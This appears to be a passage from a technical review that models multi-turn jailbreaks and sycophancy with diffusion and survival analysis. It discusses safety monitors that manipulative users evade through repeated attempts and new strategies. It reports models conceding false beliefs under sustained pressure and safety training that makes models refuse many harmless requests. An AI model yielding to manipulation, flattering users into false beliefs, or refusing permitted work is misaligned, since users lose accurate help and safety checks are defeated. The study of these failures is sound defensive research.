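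The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the new conversation and the calibration conversations must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one source. Second, the developers must have chosen the score without using the calibration conversations. Turns within a conversation need not be exchangeable or independent, so the theorem still holds when users adapt their messages to the model's replies. This is an advantage over the theorem for the cumulative-sum rule.

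The guarantee covers only manipulative conversations, so it does not limit false alarms. A monitor that halts every conversation before the first reply would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration collections and new conversations. A particular kind of manipulation may succeed more often than the target allows, and so may manipulation in general if the calibration collection is unrepresentative. Halting too early counts as success under the guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues report no lead times.

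The table shows how often an unsafe reply still reached the user at different allowed false-alarm rates. The replying model was instructed to comply readily, so that its own refusals would not hide the monitor's misses. All three rows use the same safety classifier, WildGuard.

| Source of manipulative conversations | 1% false alarms | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
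| Gemini models | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT models | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Manipulative conversations based on messages by human testers were much harder to detect than those written by language models. To stop about four in five of the human-based ones, developers would have to halt 15% of harmless conversations. SafeDream's and THRD's results rely largely on automated manipulation, so both may perform worse against people.

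The guarantee is most likely to fail when manipulation strategies change after calibration. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the monitor on ten strategies and tested it on three others, it usually but not always met its target. New strategies appear constantly, so developers would need to keep collecting conversations and recalibrating. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a user who made ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of getting through, would probably succeed at least once.

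## Turns until failure as response times

Psychologists fit the diffusion model to response times. The nearest equivalent in a conversation is the turn at which the language model first fails. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, is designed for this kind of data. Several research groups have applied it to language models, but mostly to study when models abandon a correct answer rather than when they give an unsafe reply.

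### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is later than t. The hazard h(t) is the probability of failing at turn t, given no failure before it. To survive t turns, a conversation has to avoid failure at each of them, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)).

A hazard of 10% at every turn leaves 81% of conversations without a failure after two turns and 35% after ten.

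Many conversations end before any failure, because the user leaves or the test reaches its turn limit. For such a censored conversation, we know only that any failure would have come after its last turn. The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes these conversations by calculating the hazard at each turn from those still under observation, then multiplying as above. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, 20 users then leave, and 14 of the remaining 70 conversations fail at turn 2. The estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Counting the 20 interrupted conversations as safe would give 76%, and discarding them would give 70%. The estimator assumes that conversations that end early had the same risk as those that continue. This may be false in real use, since a user who has received a firm refusal is probably more likely to leave.

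Most multi-turn tests report only the share of conversations that failed within some limit, so readers learn little about when they failed. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user disagree with each model for up to 25 turns. A five-turn test would have shown almost no difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given way on 51% of factual questions by then, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had given way on 50%. Within ten turns, the figures were 93% and 76%.

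The hazard also differs from the share of unsafe replies at a given turn, which Salmani and Lewis measured by continuing to count after the first failure. In *TAF-MED*, the medical study, 1,565 of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply failed at turn 2, a hazard of 53.7%. Then 224 of the remaining 1,350 failed at turn 3, a hazard of 16.6%. Yet 53.1% of replies at turn 3 were unsafe, because most of the unsafe ones came from conversations that had already failed. The hazard at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of follow-up question, so the pooled 53.7% combines very different risks.

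*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) is one of the few papers with Kaplan–Meier curves for unsafe replies. It defines failure as the first reply whose safety score falls below a cutoff, and it follows each conversation for at most ten turns. After its safety training, models that process images and text failed later or did not fail within ten turns. The result held for other cutoffs.

### The hazard under three accounts

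If each turn is an independent attempt with the same chance of failure, the hazard is constant. In a diffusion process with one threshold and a positive drift rate, the hazard starts near zero, because the evidence takes time to reach the threshold, then rises and levels off.

A third possibility is that some conversations are much riskier than others. Suppose half have a hazard of 0.5 at every turn and the other half 0.05. At turn 1, the pooled hazard is the average, 0.275. Half of the risky group and 95% of the safer group survive, so the risky group makes up only 34% of the conversations at turn 2. The pooled hazard then falls to 0.205, although neither group's hazard has changed.

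The table compares these accounts, using the earlier example for diffusion (a drift rate of 0.5, noise of 1 and a distance of 4) and an arbitrary hazard of 10% for independent attempts.

| Turn | Independent attempts | One-threshold diffusion | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.04% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.8% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% | 5.1% |
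| 20 | 10% | 16% | 5.0% |

The diffusion hazard declines slightly after its peak because most of the remaining conversations have evidence that is still far from the threshold. It approaches v²/(2s²), or about 12% per turn here, which does not depend on the distance to the threshold. A defense that raises the threshold therefore greatly reduces the early hazard but has less and less effect later, while one that lowers the drift rate also reduces the late hazard.

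If each conversation has a constant hazard, the hazard across a mixture of conversations cannot rise, because the riskiest ones tend to fail first. A rising hazard therefore requires something to change within conversations, such as the accumulated evidence or the strength of the user's messages. A falling hazard is less informative, because it can come from such a mixture or from diffusion with a negative drift rate. With negative drift, the hazard rises at first and then falls as conversations that will never fail become a growing share of those left. With a strong leak, the hazard soon becomes constant, so only the first few turns distinguish leaky accumulation from independent attempts.

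### Separate attempts at requests of mixed difficulty

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts that start afresh, so nothing can accumulate between them. If the model fails on a request with probability p per attempt, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This formula agreed with the data for each of 159 harmful requests to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For most of the models, though, the negative logarithm of the average failure rate across requests fell as a power of k, much more slowly than for any single request.

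The slow decline comes from requests with a very small p. Suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The share of requests without a failure after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), and the pooled hazard at attempt k is also 1/(k + 1). The pooled hazard falls from 50% at the first attempt to 33% at the second and 9% at the tenth, even though the hazard for each request stays constant. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the density of p near zero also follows a power law. The curve for Llama 3 8B was an exception and fell faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because the model failed on every request within the permitted number of attempts and so had no group of highly resistant requests.

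This curve resembles the many-shot power law, although k here counts separate attempts rather than examples in one prompt. It still shows that a pooled curve may not describe how a single conversation behaves. Researchers can avoid this problem by running each request many times or by comparing attempts only within the same request. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach for AI agents that use tools, giving each request its own baseline hazard and treating requests without a failure as censored.

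### Factual errors over eight follow-ups

The most detailed survival analysis of conversations, *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), covers factual consistency, not unsafe behavior. It analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The questions came from MT-Consistency, a set of 700 questions in 39 subjects. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) had introduced this set, along with a score that rewards early stability and recovery. After a correct first answer, the model received up to eight follow-ups that expressed doubt, disagreed or applied social pressure. The event was the first answer inconsistent with the correct one, and conversations without one were censored after the eighth follow-up.

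To measure changes of topic, Li and colleagues converted each user message into a vector and calculated the distance between consecutive messages. The distance at the current turn measures abrupt change, and the sum of all distances so far measures cumulative change. They used these measures, along with message length, subject, difficulty and the identity of the language model, as predictors in two main kinds of statistical model. A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the predictors, while an accelerated failure time model uses them to stretch or shrink the time until failure.

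Abrupt change had the largest effect. For GPT-4o, it had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 in the Cox model, and it cut the time to failure by about 85% in the accelerated failure time model. Cumulative change appeared protective, with a lower hazard in the Cox model and a time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in the accelerated failure time model.

"Topic change" may be a misleading name for this measure. The follow-ups came from eight fixed types, so the distance between two messages depends heavily on which types follow each other. Some types name a specific wrong answer, which could both increase the distance and put more pressure on the model. The predictors did not include message type, so the effect of abrupt change may partly come from more persuasive messages.

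A Cox model also assumes that a predictor multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. This assumption failed for abrupt change (p = 0.032 and 0.021 in two versions of the model). A diffusion process would usually violate it too, because the same push has a larger effect when the evidence is already near the threshold. But the test shows only that the effect varied between turns.

Li and colleagues conclude that the risk of failure accelerates as pressure continues, partly because the accelerated failure time models predicted later rounds much better than the Cox models. Better prediction is indirect evidence about the shape of the hazard. At round 8, the mean squared error of the predicted survival probabilities was about 0.45 for the Cox models, and 0.027 and 0.000 for two of the alternatives. Errors that small are suspicious, since these models used summaries of each conversation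 as predictors and the summaries may have revealed how long it lasted.

### Does cumulative change protect a conversation?

Each new message adds to the cumulative measure, so only long conversations can reach high values. If every pair of consecutive messages were 0.5 apart, a conversation that failed at the second follow-up would have a total of 0.5, and one that reached the eighth would have 3.5. Predicting duration from these totals would make change appear to lengthen survival, even if it had no effect. This error could affect the accelerated failure time models if their summaries include the final total.

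The Cox models compare conversations that have reached the same turn, which removes this link between duration and the total, but survivorship can still affect them. Suppose that half of the questions are fragile and half are sturdy. A large change causes failure in 60% of conversations with fragile questions and 6% of those with sturdy ones, while a small change causes failure in 30% and 3%. Conversations with fragile questions then make up 30% of the survivors after a large change and 42% after a small one. If all the survivors next receive a small change, 11% of those with the higher total fail, compared with 14% of those with the lower total. Larger earlier change appears protective here only because it removed more of the conversations with fragile questions.

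Li and colleagues interpret the result as models adapting to gradual changes in a conversation, and they argue that the agreement between the two kinds of model rules out a statistical artifact. But survivorship could bias both estimates in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence against an artifact.

Their comparison of risk groups is also hard to reconcile with a protective effect. They describe the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change, and its median survival was 4.2 rounds, against at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. If cumulative change were protective, the high-risk group should have lasted longest. The reported survival times differ slightly between statistical models, so the description may be wrong and the groups may be based on each model's predicted risk. Either way, these data do not establish that gradual change makes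 a conversation safer.

### A monitor based on predicted survival

Li and colleagues also turned an accelerated failure time model into a monitor. At each turn it calculates the probability of failure within the next two turns, given that none has occurred:

risk at turn t = 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t).

The monitor raises an alert when this risk exceeds a level chosen on the training data. The researchers compared the monitor with a simple rule that uses only the amount of topic change.

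| | Survival-based monitor | Topic-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations flagged before failure | 76% | 62% |
| Censored conversations flagged | 19% | 32% |
| Average turn of first alert, failing conversations | 3.3 | 3.9 |

When the monitor flagged a conversation that later failed, it did so a median of two turns before the failure. The results cover only 140 conversations, although the test set is described as a fifth of the data, which should be at least 800. Of the 140, 88 failed. If only 1% had failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 25 false alarms for every correct one. The test used recorded conversations, so it did not show whether acting on an alert would have prevented the failure.

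### Agents that wait for a reward

In these conversations the user's messages change from turn to turn, which makes any rise in the hazard hard to interpret. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used a much more uniform task, based on a psychological experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose between taking a small reward and waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward ended the run, and runs in which the agent waited to the end were censored. The 84,540 runs covered eight models and varied the agent's assigned persona, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to use a self-questioning tool.

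The pooled hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% over the remaining steps. This looks like mixed difficulty, and the unpooled results support that reading. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike. A child persona raised the odds of taking the reward at a given step by a factor of 8.65 compared with an adult persona. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the early spike largely disappeared. In diffusion terms, some personas may start the agent close to the threshold.

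Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second rise at steps 14 to 19. Mixed difficulty with constant hazards cannot produce this, and in the runs without visible companions, no other party applied pressure. Something about the longer history or the later step number must have changed the models' behavior. Accumulation could explain this, but so could confusion about the rules, which agents gave as a reason mainly for late failures.

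The study also shows survivorship. The share of companions that an agent has seen take the reward can only rise during a run, yet the average among remaining agents sometimes fell. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that agents who saw many others take the reward were more likely to take it themselves and leave the sample. A cumulative measure of exposure can therefore make exposure look protective even when it increases the risk.

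### Turn of Flip and Number of Flip

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) proposes two simpler measures for five-turn conversations. Turn of Flip is the average number of turns for which a model keeps the expected position. Number of Flip is the average number of times it changes position from one turn to the next. The paper tests 17 models on debates, questions with a false premise and questions based on a stereotype.

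Turn of Flip includes timing, but very different hazards can give the same average. If half of the conversations fail immediately and the rest reach the five-turn limit, the average is 2.5 turns, the same as if half fail after two turns and half after three. The limit also hides differences that would appear later. In the debates, o3-mini scored 4.97 out of 5, so nearly all its conversations were censored and we can't tell how long it would have lasted.

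The debates are useful for studying accumulation because the user repeated exactly the same disagreement each time. In the other two settings, the kind of argument changed in a fixed order, so a higher hazard at turn 4 could come from either the turn's position in the conversation or the kind of argument used there.

Number of Flip shows whether a first failure lasts. Qwen2.5-7B changed position an average of 2.63 times per debate, out of a possible four. If its answers had been independent, with a fixed probability of agreeing with the user after each disagreement, the average could not have been much above 2. The model therefore tended to return to its original position after conceding, and to concede again after returning. This is the opposite of inertia, and it is incompatible with a threshold that ends the process once crossed. Larger models rarely changed position, with averages of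 0.02 changes for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.08 for GPT-4o.

### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

Tang and colleagues extended this kind of test to 25 turns and replaced the fixed follow-ups with a simulated user who reads each reply before answering. The user never concedes and must introduce a new argument at every turn. A conversation ends in "collapse" when the model asserts the false belief in its own voice. The test used 100 questions with a false premise and 100 based on a stereotype.

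Differences between models are clearer with the longer limit. On the factual questions, with a limit of 5 turns, the average turn of collapse was 4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra. With a limit of 25, the averages were 6.0 and 14.7.

The published collapse rates can also be used to estimate the average hazard per turn within each interval. The table gives these estimates for the factual questions, excluding the few that a model got wrong at the first turn.

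| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 32.2% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.1% | 8.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

For three of the models, the hazard stayed level or fell after turn 5, then fell after turn 10, as mixed difficulty predicts. Gemini's hazard doubled before it fell. At the earlier rate, Gemini would have collapsed on about 27 of the 49 remaining questions by turn 10, but it collapsed on 42. Only seven questions remained after that, so its later figures are very uncertain.

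GPT-5.6 Terra showed a delay on the stereotype questions, with no collapses in the first five turns and ten in the next five. If the hazard had been constant from turn 2 to turn 10, the chance of all ten falling in the last five turns would have been about 0.3%. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the pattern is the most striking among several models and settings. Still, a distant threshold would produce a delay followed by failures.

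Other results from the same experiment fit accumulation less well. A judge model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 (most firmly) to 0 (collapse). If this score tracked accumulated evidence, a decline should have predicted a later collapse, but it did not do so reliably. Either the score is a poor measure of the evidence, or many collapses come from a single effective message. The sampling temperature made little difference. DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 25 was between 91% and 93% at all four settings, so randomness in its word choice does not seem to cause its collapses.

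### When the user adapts

Tang and colleagues also varied the simulated user, testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on the factual questions. With the full version of the user, 50% of conversations had collapsed by turn 5, and 84% of the rest had collapsed by turn 25. A less capable model in the user's role was almost as effective at first, with 46% collapsing by turn 5, but only 54% of the rest had collapsed by turn 25. When the stronger user was limited to four strategies, 33% had collapsed by turn 5 and 72% of the rest by turn 25. With fixed follow-ups, only 20% had collapsed by turn 5, when the script ended.

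The hazard late in a conversation therefore depends on whether the user can keep finding effective arguments, and it could fall because the user is running out of them. The user's adaptation also makes it harder to estimate how much each kind of message contributes. The model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal and on 20.0% of turns with an appeal to logic. But the user chose each tactic after reading the last reply, and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

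The hazard can rise even without accumulation if the user never repeats an argument. Suppose there are eight kinds of argument, exactly one works on a given question, and the user tries them in random order. The hazard is 1/8 at the first attempt, 1/7 at the second, 1/2 at the seventh and 1 at the eighth. The model's susceptibility to each argument has not changed, and each failed attempt only leaves fewer arguments untried. This could explain part of the rise for Gemini in SPINE, and part of the acceleration that Li and colleagues infer from eight types of follow-up. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem in their debates by repeating a single message, but those conversations lasted only five turns.

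## Thinking tokens as response times within a reply

Psychologists fit the diffusion model to the time a person takes to make a single decision, which is a finer measure than the turn of first failure. A reasoning model's thinking looks like a counterpart to that decision time, because it comes between reading a request and answering it, and its length varies. If evidence accumulates during thinking, the reasoning model should think for longer when compliance and refusal are closely matched, and how the thinking unfolds should affect whether it complies or refuses.

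### Four substitutes for seconds

Clock time is the easiest measure to record and the least useful. It depends on the hardware, the network and the number of other users on the server. Apart from these factors, it mostly tracks the token count. In one engineering application, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that response time rose linearly with the number of output tokens and did not correlate significantly with input length. Without step-by-step reasoning, some short answers still took disproportionately long.

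Counting thinking tokens avoids the server's delays, but the count also reflects a model's style and training. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) gave six models the same decisions. OpenAI's o3 averaged 304 thinking tokens per decision, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 898, and the small open-weight model Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 2,101. Token counts are comparable only within one model, since Qwen's average of about seven times o3's doesn't mean the decisions were seven times as hard for Qwen.

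The token count also includes whatever the model writes after settling on an answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often had the correct answer before they stopped thinking, and that further reasoning sometimes led them away from it. In diffusion terms, such a trace (the written record of the model's thinking) includes both decision time and non-decision time, and the amount of non-decision time varies by question. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) points out that a prompt or setting that shortens a trace may only make the model stop sooner, rather than reach its answer sooner.

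A third measure is the number of tokens in the visible reply before a refusal. This number is usually close to zero for a model that doesn't think first, because refusals tend to begin with the first words. It is more informative when a model starts to comply and then refuses, though even then the text can be misleading. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues tracked an internal refusal signal through each reply in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, and found failures in which the model's internal recovery was incomplete but the text showed no sign of it.

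The last candidate is the difference in log-probability between a refusing and a complying first word, which measures the evidence rather than the time. It works best when the model must answer immediately. The first word of a thinking trace is nearly useless because traces often open the same way whatever the outcome. By the end of the trace, the outcome is usually so certain that the difference would be extreme for almost every request.

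### Does thinking take longer on harder decisions?

The diffusion model with two thresholds predicts slower decisions when the evidence is weaker. If each threshold is 4 away from the starting point and the noise is 1, a decision takes 7.7 steps on average at a drift rate of 0.5 and 16 steps at a drift rate of zero.

Thinking length follows this pattern on many tasks. MIT News reported in November 2025 on a study in which reasoning models did the most processing on the problems that took people longest. According to Davidson, the correlations in that study ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. According to the McGovern Institute, where the researchers work, they caution that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the actual computation probably doesn't happen in language.

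Long questions take longer to read, which could produce some of this agreement, so *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) controlled for length. 120 people and several models chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. The correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model that wrote out its steps on request, reached 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from the result for DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at a higher sampling temperature raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single trace is a noisy measure of a model's usual effort.

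Davidson's study, first posted in August 2025, uses the task closest to a safety decision. Davidson showed 1,854 US adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty of each choice in advance by varying how offensive the two posts were. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained a slur, people took 31% longer than on other pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more thinking tokens.

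For single decisions, human response time and thinking length correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size left the correlation about as low as for single decisions, so the increase comes from the content of the posts. Thinking length is therefore a good guide to which kinds of decision people find hard, but not to how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

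Human response times and trace lengths differed more in their distributions than in their averages. A diffusion process with fixed parameters produces a single peak with a long tail of slow responses. Human times had one peak, but trace lengths for five of the six models did not follow this pattern. They were short for pairs that differed greatly in offensiveness and long for similar pairs. Davidson notes that a single process could produce two peaks given a mix of easy and hard pairs. Human times did not show two peaks for the same mix, though they were much noisier, which might have hidden them.

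*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) found no general correspondence between people's response times and the number of thinking tokens models used. In two experiments with 50 items each, Italian speakers matched invented words to real ones by apparent meaning. The researchers compared the speakers' response times with the thinking token counts of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 under two prompts, which gave eight correlations. Only one was significant (0.28, for o4-mini). Even if there were no relationship, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

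A study with 50 items would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time, so this result does not rule out a modest relationship. The models also seemed to approach the task differently from people. In the first experiment, where both options were invented words, neither reasoning model agreed with the participants significantly more often than chance. If a model does not use the cues that make an item easy or hard for people, its thinking length is unlikely to track human difficulty. Similarly, a request that seems borderline to a person may not seem borderline to a model.

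### Amount of text and strength of evidence

A task can also be hard because there is more material to process, which the diffusion model treats differently from weak evidence. In the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues, all seven models produced much longer thinking traces when there were more letters. Bringing the two target letters closer in number lengthened the traces much less, although this kind of weaker evidence slows people down when they judge moving dots. This makes sense if most of the thinking went into recounting the letters.

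A model may think longer at turn 30 than at turn 3 just because it has more text to review. Anyone using trace length to detect growing conflict in a conversation would have to compare it with trace length in harmless conversations of the same length.

Developers can also set how much effort a model puts into thinking. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort levels on six reasoning tasks. The match between trace length and human response time stayed the same at every level. They conclude that the setting limits how long a trace can become, while training determines which problems get more thinking. A time limit cuts off only the longest decisions, whereas a lower evidence threshold speeds up all of them. The setting therefore seems to differ from an instruction to be careful, which appears to make people wait for more evidence.

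### Refusal before thinking

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested whether a model's decision to refuse forms during thinking. They gave thousands of harmful and harmless requests to four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). They then trained a linear classifier to predict from each model's hidden state at the first thinking token whether the final reply would be a refusal.

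The AUROC (the chance that a refused request ranks above an answered one) was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. Ri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the first thinking word instead of the hidden state. It performed at about chance for three models and reached only 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the information was in the activations and not in the visible text.

They then looked for the same signal while the models were reading the request. It was weak over most of the text and rose sharply near the end. A total that built up with each word should have grown more evenly. The model more likely works out its response late, drawing on the whole request at once.

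Once thinking began, it changed the outcome little. The researchers cut traces off at 20% of their length and generated eight replies from each partial trace. Variation among the replies averaged below 0.2 on a scale where an even split between refusal and compliance scores 1, about what a split of 94 to 6 would give. The usual outcome matched that of replies generated without thinking for 70% to 97% of requests.

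The written reasoning sometimes gave a different impression. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one change of direction, such as a sentence leaning toward refusal followed by one leaning toward compliance. To measure each change's effect, Ri and colleagues generated 100 replies from the trace before the change and 100 from the trace after it. The refusal rate did not differ significantly between the two sets for 71% to 92% of the changes. A researcher who scored each sentence as a step toward refusal or compliance would thus record many steps that had no detectable effect on the outcome. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

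### Why the trace can still matter

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* seems to find the opposite. It sampled five separate traces for each of 1,946 requests, then up to five replies from each trace. Replies to the same request varied much less when they followed the same trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, which both studies tested, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. Different traces for one request could lead to different outcomes, so the request alone did not always determine whether the model complied.

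Both results can hold because one compares different requests and the other compares different traces for the same request. Suppose a model always refuses 30% of requests, always answers another 30%, and refuses or answers the remaining 40% with equal probability, depending on the trace. A classifier that could tell these three groups apart, but not distinguish requests within a group, would have an AUROC of 0.92, well within the range Ri and colleagues report. Yet for the remaining 40% of requests, holding the trace fixed would remove all the variation in each request's outcome.

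To examine the course of thinking, the studies also sampled requests differently. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, most of which were probably clear-cut for the model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sampled 32 requests per model from those whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, and generated ten continuations after successive sentences. In a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation decreased gradually over the trace.

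The distilled model's behavior looks like one large step at the start, which a diffusion process with small independent increments would not produce. GPT-OSS-20B is a better candidate for accumulation. Its gradual average could hide sudden changes in individual traces, but the traces shown in the paper also tend to change gradually. These traces are rough because each point uses ten continuations, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The two models also differ in size and training, and either difference could explain the contrast.

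### Starting point and drift rate within a reply

On this time scale, the starting point is the model's log-odds after it reads the conversation and before it starts thinking. It includes the evidence accumulated over earlier turns. The results of Ri and colleagues suggest that this starting point largely determines the outcome for most single requests. If the same is true in long conversations, pressure from earlier turns has had most of its effect before the model writes its first thinking token. This is an extrapolation, because they did not test conversations with several turns.

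Accumulation is still possible when the outcome can be predicted early, because in the diffusion model the outcome depends partly on the starting point. Suppose the thresholds for refusal and compliance are 8 apart and the drift rate is zero. A process that starts 1 below the refusal threshold ends in refusal 87.5% of the time, although everything after the start is noise. To measure what thinking adds, researchers have to compare many traces from the same starting point.

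If thinking gathered evidence about whether a request is harmful, the drift should be toward refusal for harmful requests and toward compliance for harmless ones. Ri and colleagues instead found that turning thinking on made three of the models more compliant in general and GPT-OSS-20B more inclined to refuse, so no model improved on both kinds of request. A shift in the same direction for both kinds looks more like a change in the starting point or the threshold than a better reading of the evidence.

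The defenses they tested mostly had the same effect. One of them, ThinkSafe, fine-tunes a model on safety-minded traces that the model has generated itself. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. In log-odds, the shift toward refusal was 2.7 for harmful requests and 2.5 for harmless ones, so the model had become more reluctant without getting much better at telling them apart. Another method, RAPO, had less even effects on Olmo-3-7B-Think, with shifts of 2.4 and 1.3, which implies some improvement in discrimination. It still left the model refusing half of all harmless requests, against 21% before. (The harmful requests came from deliberately difficult test sets, so the initial compliance rates are higher than in ordinary testing.)

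### More thinking against many-shot prompts

Early results on thinking and safety were more encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., January 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic problems accompanied by many-shot prompts that pushed them toward a particular wrong answer. The models had been told to ignore these prompts. Longer prompts caused more failures, but at any given length, the failure rate tended toward zero as the models thought more.

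When the wrong answer was seven times the correct one, however, more thinking raised the failure rate at first and then lowered it. The researchers believe that a model with very little thinking could not calculate the wrong answer, so it did not follow the examples even when they influenced it. They think some thinking let it calculate that answer, and more thinking led it to reject the examples.

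A diffusion process can also produce a rise followed by a fall. If the drift rate is negative, noise carries some cases over the threshold before the drift brings them back below it. With a threshold 1 above the starting point, noise of 1 and a drift rate of −0.1, the share above the threshold reaches 26% after ten steps and then declines. Arithmetic ability is the more natural explanation here, because the rise appeared with the wrong answer that took the most calculation. This explanation also shows a general problem with treating thinking as time, because thinking can improve a model's ability to do what the prompt asks as well as its judgment about whether to do it.

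For requests that resembled real misuse, however, more thinking did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because it was often debatable whether an answer broke the rules. Many-shot prompts succeeded with these requests in under 5% of cases in the original wording and up to 25% in another. In a separate test with 40 human testers, a successful manipulation took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of thinking, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

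Later work makes it doubtful that more thinking improves safety judgments in general. Ri and colleagues also forced models to think past the point where they would have stopped, which rarely changed the outcomes. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked models whether someone had broken a rule when the rule's wording and purpose conflicted. Raising the reasoning effort made no detectable difference in most models, though GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat more weight to the purpose. Telling models that they had little time, which changes how people judge such cases, had mixed effects across models.

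These results are consistent with each other if thinking helps when there is something to work out. An arithmetic problem has an answer a model can calculate and check, so each step can add evidence against wrong answers. With an ambiguous request, the model may have already judged whether to answer when it read the request, so further thinking would add little new evidence.

### A delay while the reply is being written

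Evidence of harm can also appear later, in the visible reply. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) used thousands of harmless and harmful instructions to map two regions in a model's hidden states. It then followed replies to successful manipulations token by token, measuring whether the hidden state was closer to the harmless or the harmful region. At the end of the prompt, these conversations often looked like harmless ones, but the hidden states moved toward the harmful region as the models wrote their replies.

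The paper calls the delay before this happens "drift latency", a term unrelated to drift rate. On average, Llama-2-7B stayed on the safe side of the monitor's threshold for more than 37 tokens, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost immediately. Liu and colleagues interpret a longer delay as a sign of a more robust model.

A model that had committed to complying at the first word would still show the delay if it wrote a polite introduction before the harmful details, so the delay may not be a decision time. Hidden states reflect the text written so far, and that text becomes recognizably harmful only when the details appear. The reported curves are also averages, so they may hide sudden jumps. The researchers followed only manipulations that had succeeded, so they could not see whether replies that ended in refusal began in the same way.

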